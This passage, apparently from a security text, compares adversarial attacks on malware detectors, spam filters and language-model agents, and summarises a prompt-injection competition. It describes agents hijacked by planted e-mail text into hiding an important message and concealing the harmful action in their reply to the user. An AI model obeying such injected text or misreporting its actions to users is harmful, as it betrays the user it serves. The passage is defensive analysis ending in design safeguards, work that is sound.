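Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector adds up a weight for each feature and flags any total of 1 or more. A program that steals passwords scores 1.4, of which 0.9 comes from the code that does the stealing. Removing that code would lower the score most, but the program could no longer steal passwords. The attacker instead adds a harmless component with a weight of −0.5. The component needs a certain software library, which has a weight of +0.2, so the total is 1.1 and the detector still flags the program.

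Pierazzi and colleagues call such unplanned changes side-effect features. If x is the original list of features and δ is the change the attacker wanted, she ends up with x + δ + η, where η is the side effects. She usually can't calculate η in advance, and it may help or hurt the attack.

They divide the restrictions on the attacker into four kinds:

- She can make only certain changes automatically.
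- The altered program must keep its function.
- It must look plausible to a human analyst.
- The changes must survive any processing before the model runs, such as the removal of unused code.

No general method can prove that two programs always do the same thing, so researchers check the second condition by running tests.

Printed spectacle frames are subject to similar restrictions, such as having to use printable colours, and Pierazzi and colleagues put the 2016 attack on face recognition in the same category. A physical attack on a face login therefore has more in common with malware evasion than a digital attack does.

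Attackers can search by trial and error, keeping the changes that help. They can also prepare on a surrogate model first. *REPLICANT* (2026) learns on a surrogate which changes tend to work, then queries the real detector. Attackers must keep the program working, which makes evasion harder but often doesn't prevent it. *Tarallo* (2025) reports success rates of up to 99% against detectors that monitor what a program does when it runs, with the malicious function intact.

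Still, a working evasion may not exist. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that a detector might flag every version in V(m), so no method can guarantee success against every detector. This is a weak result, because a useless detector that flags every file is enough to prove it. But it does show a difference from face logins, where the user's own face always works. The only programs a malware detector has to accept are ordinary ones, which don't steal passwords.

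Spammers face a similar restriction, since the altered message must still persuade its reader. Vassilev and colleagues mention a demonstration in which researchers got past the e-mail protection of the security company Proofpoint by training a surrogate model and using what they learned from it against the real system.

Malware detectors may be easier to poison than face recognition systems. Vassilev and colleagues note that anyone can submit files to the shared platforms that collect malware samples, where antivirus software or another outside process labels them. An outsider could therefore get files into a detector's training data without a dishonest employee's help, though the outsider wouldn't choose the labels.

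### Language-model agents

An agent reads web pages, e-mails and files to carry out a task for its user. Its language model receives the user's instructions and this material as one stream of text, so someone who can edit a page or send an e-mail can include text that the model treats as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues identify the lack of separate channels as the weakness underlying this attack, called indirect prompt injection. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs an outsider's text as a command.

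An attacker has far more outputs to choose from with an agent than at a face login, where a picture of a face can only change a score. The attacker can use a hidden instruction to request anything the agent is able to do.

Vassilev and colleagues warn that an integrity attack on generative AI can exploit people's trust in the system. Their examples include false summaries, suppressed sources and recommendations for fraudulent products. An attacker can also hijack an agent so that it performs the attacker's task instead of, or in addition to, the user's. The user is often the victim of these attacks.

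*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a public competition. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Some agents used tools such as e-mail, others wrote software, and others operated a computer through its screen. In one scenario, the user asked about urgent e-mails, and the attacker, who controlled the text of a marketing e-mail in the inbox, tried to make the agent mark an important message as read and leave it out of its summary.

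In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply to the user concealed it. Overall, 8,648 attempts, or about 3.2%, succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that used tools were the most vulnerable, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for those that operated a computer and 2.5% for those that wrote software.

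Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for attacks with a single message, because participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers would usually know less. But the rates are averages that include every failed draft, so, like an FMR, they don't limit how often a prepared attacker can succeed. An attacker who can practise on the same model would send only a text that had already worked. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. For Claude Opus 4.5, that is about a hundred times the average rate.

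Attacks also transferred between models, but mostly from models that were harder to fool to weaker ones. The 44 selected attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A model that is hard to fool therefore seems to be the better surrogate for attacking agents, whereas in face recognition the most useful surrogate was one that resembled the target.

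The models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist attacks better. In the reruns, 16% of the selected attacks worked on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, participants had developed some of those attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none on Gemini 3 Pro, so the comparison favours the newer model.

### What the systems share

In all these systems, an outsider supplies the input and wants a particular output. The outsider can often practise first on the system itself or on a surrogate. Other parts of the face recognition example don't apply to these systems.

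| | Face or speaker verification | Malware filter | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical threshold | Yes | Usually | No |
| Enrolled reference | Yes | No | No |
| Measured error rate without a deliberate attack | FMR | Only a rough equivalent | No |

A developer can measure how much known malware a filter misses, but this differs from measuring how often strangers happen to resemble a user, because the malware's writers may already have been trying to evade detection. It is hard to imagine even a rough equivalent for an agent, because an ordinary e-mail hardly ever happens to tell the agent to pay a stranger. An agent's operator also has no threshold to raise when attacks become more common.

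The advice about access control does apply to other systems. A model's output should not be the only basis for granting authority. A bank can require the customer's enrolled phone as well as a matching voice. A computer can restrict what a new program may do even after it passes the malware filter.

Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing agents on the assumption that prompt injection will sometimes succeed. One option is to use several models with different permissions, so that the model that reads outside text can't make payments. Adding a second model to look for attacks gives weaker protection, because both models may fail on the same inputs.

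A company can also require the user to approve every payment. But successful attacks in the competition usually hid the harmful action from the user, so approval based on the agent's summary might give no protection. Ordinary software outside the model should show the user the actual recipient and amount, and block the payment until the user confirms them.
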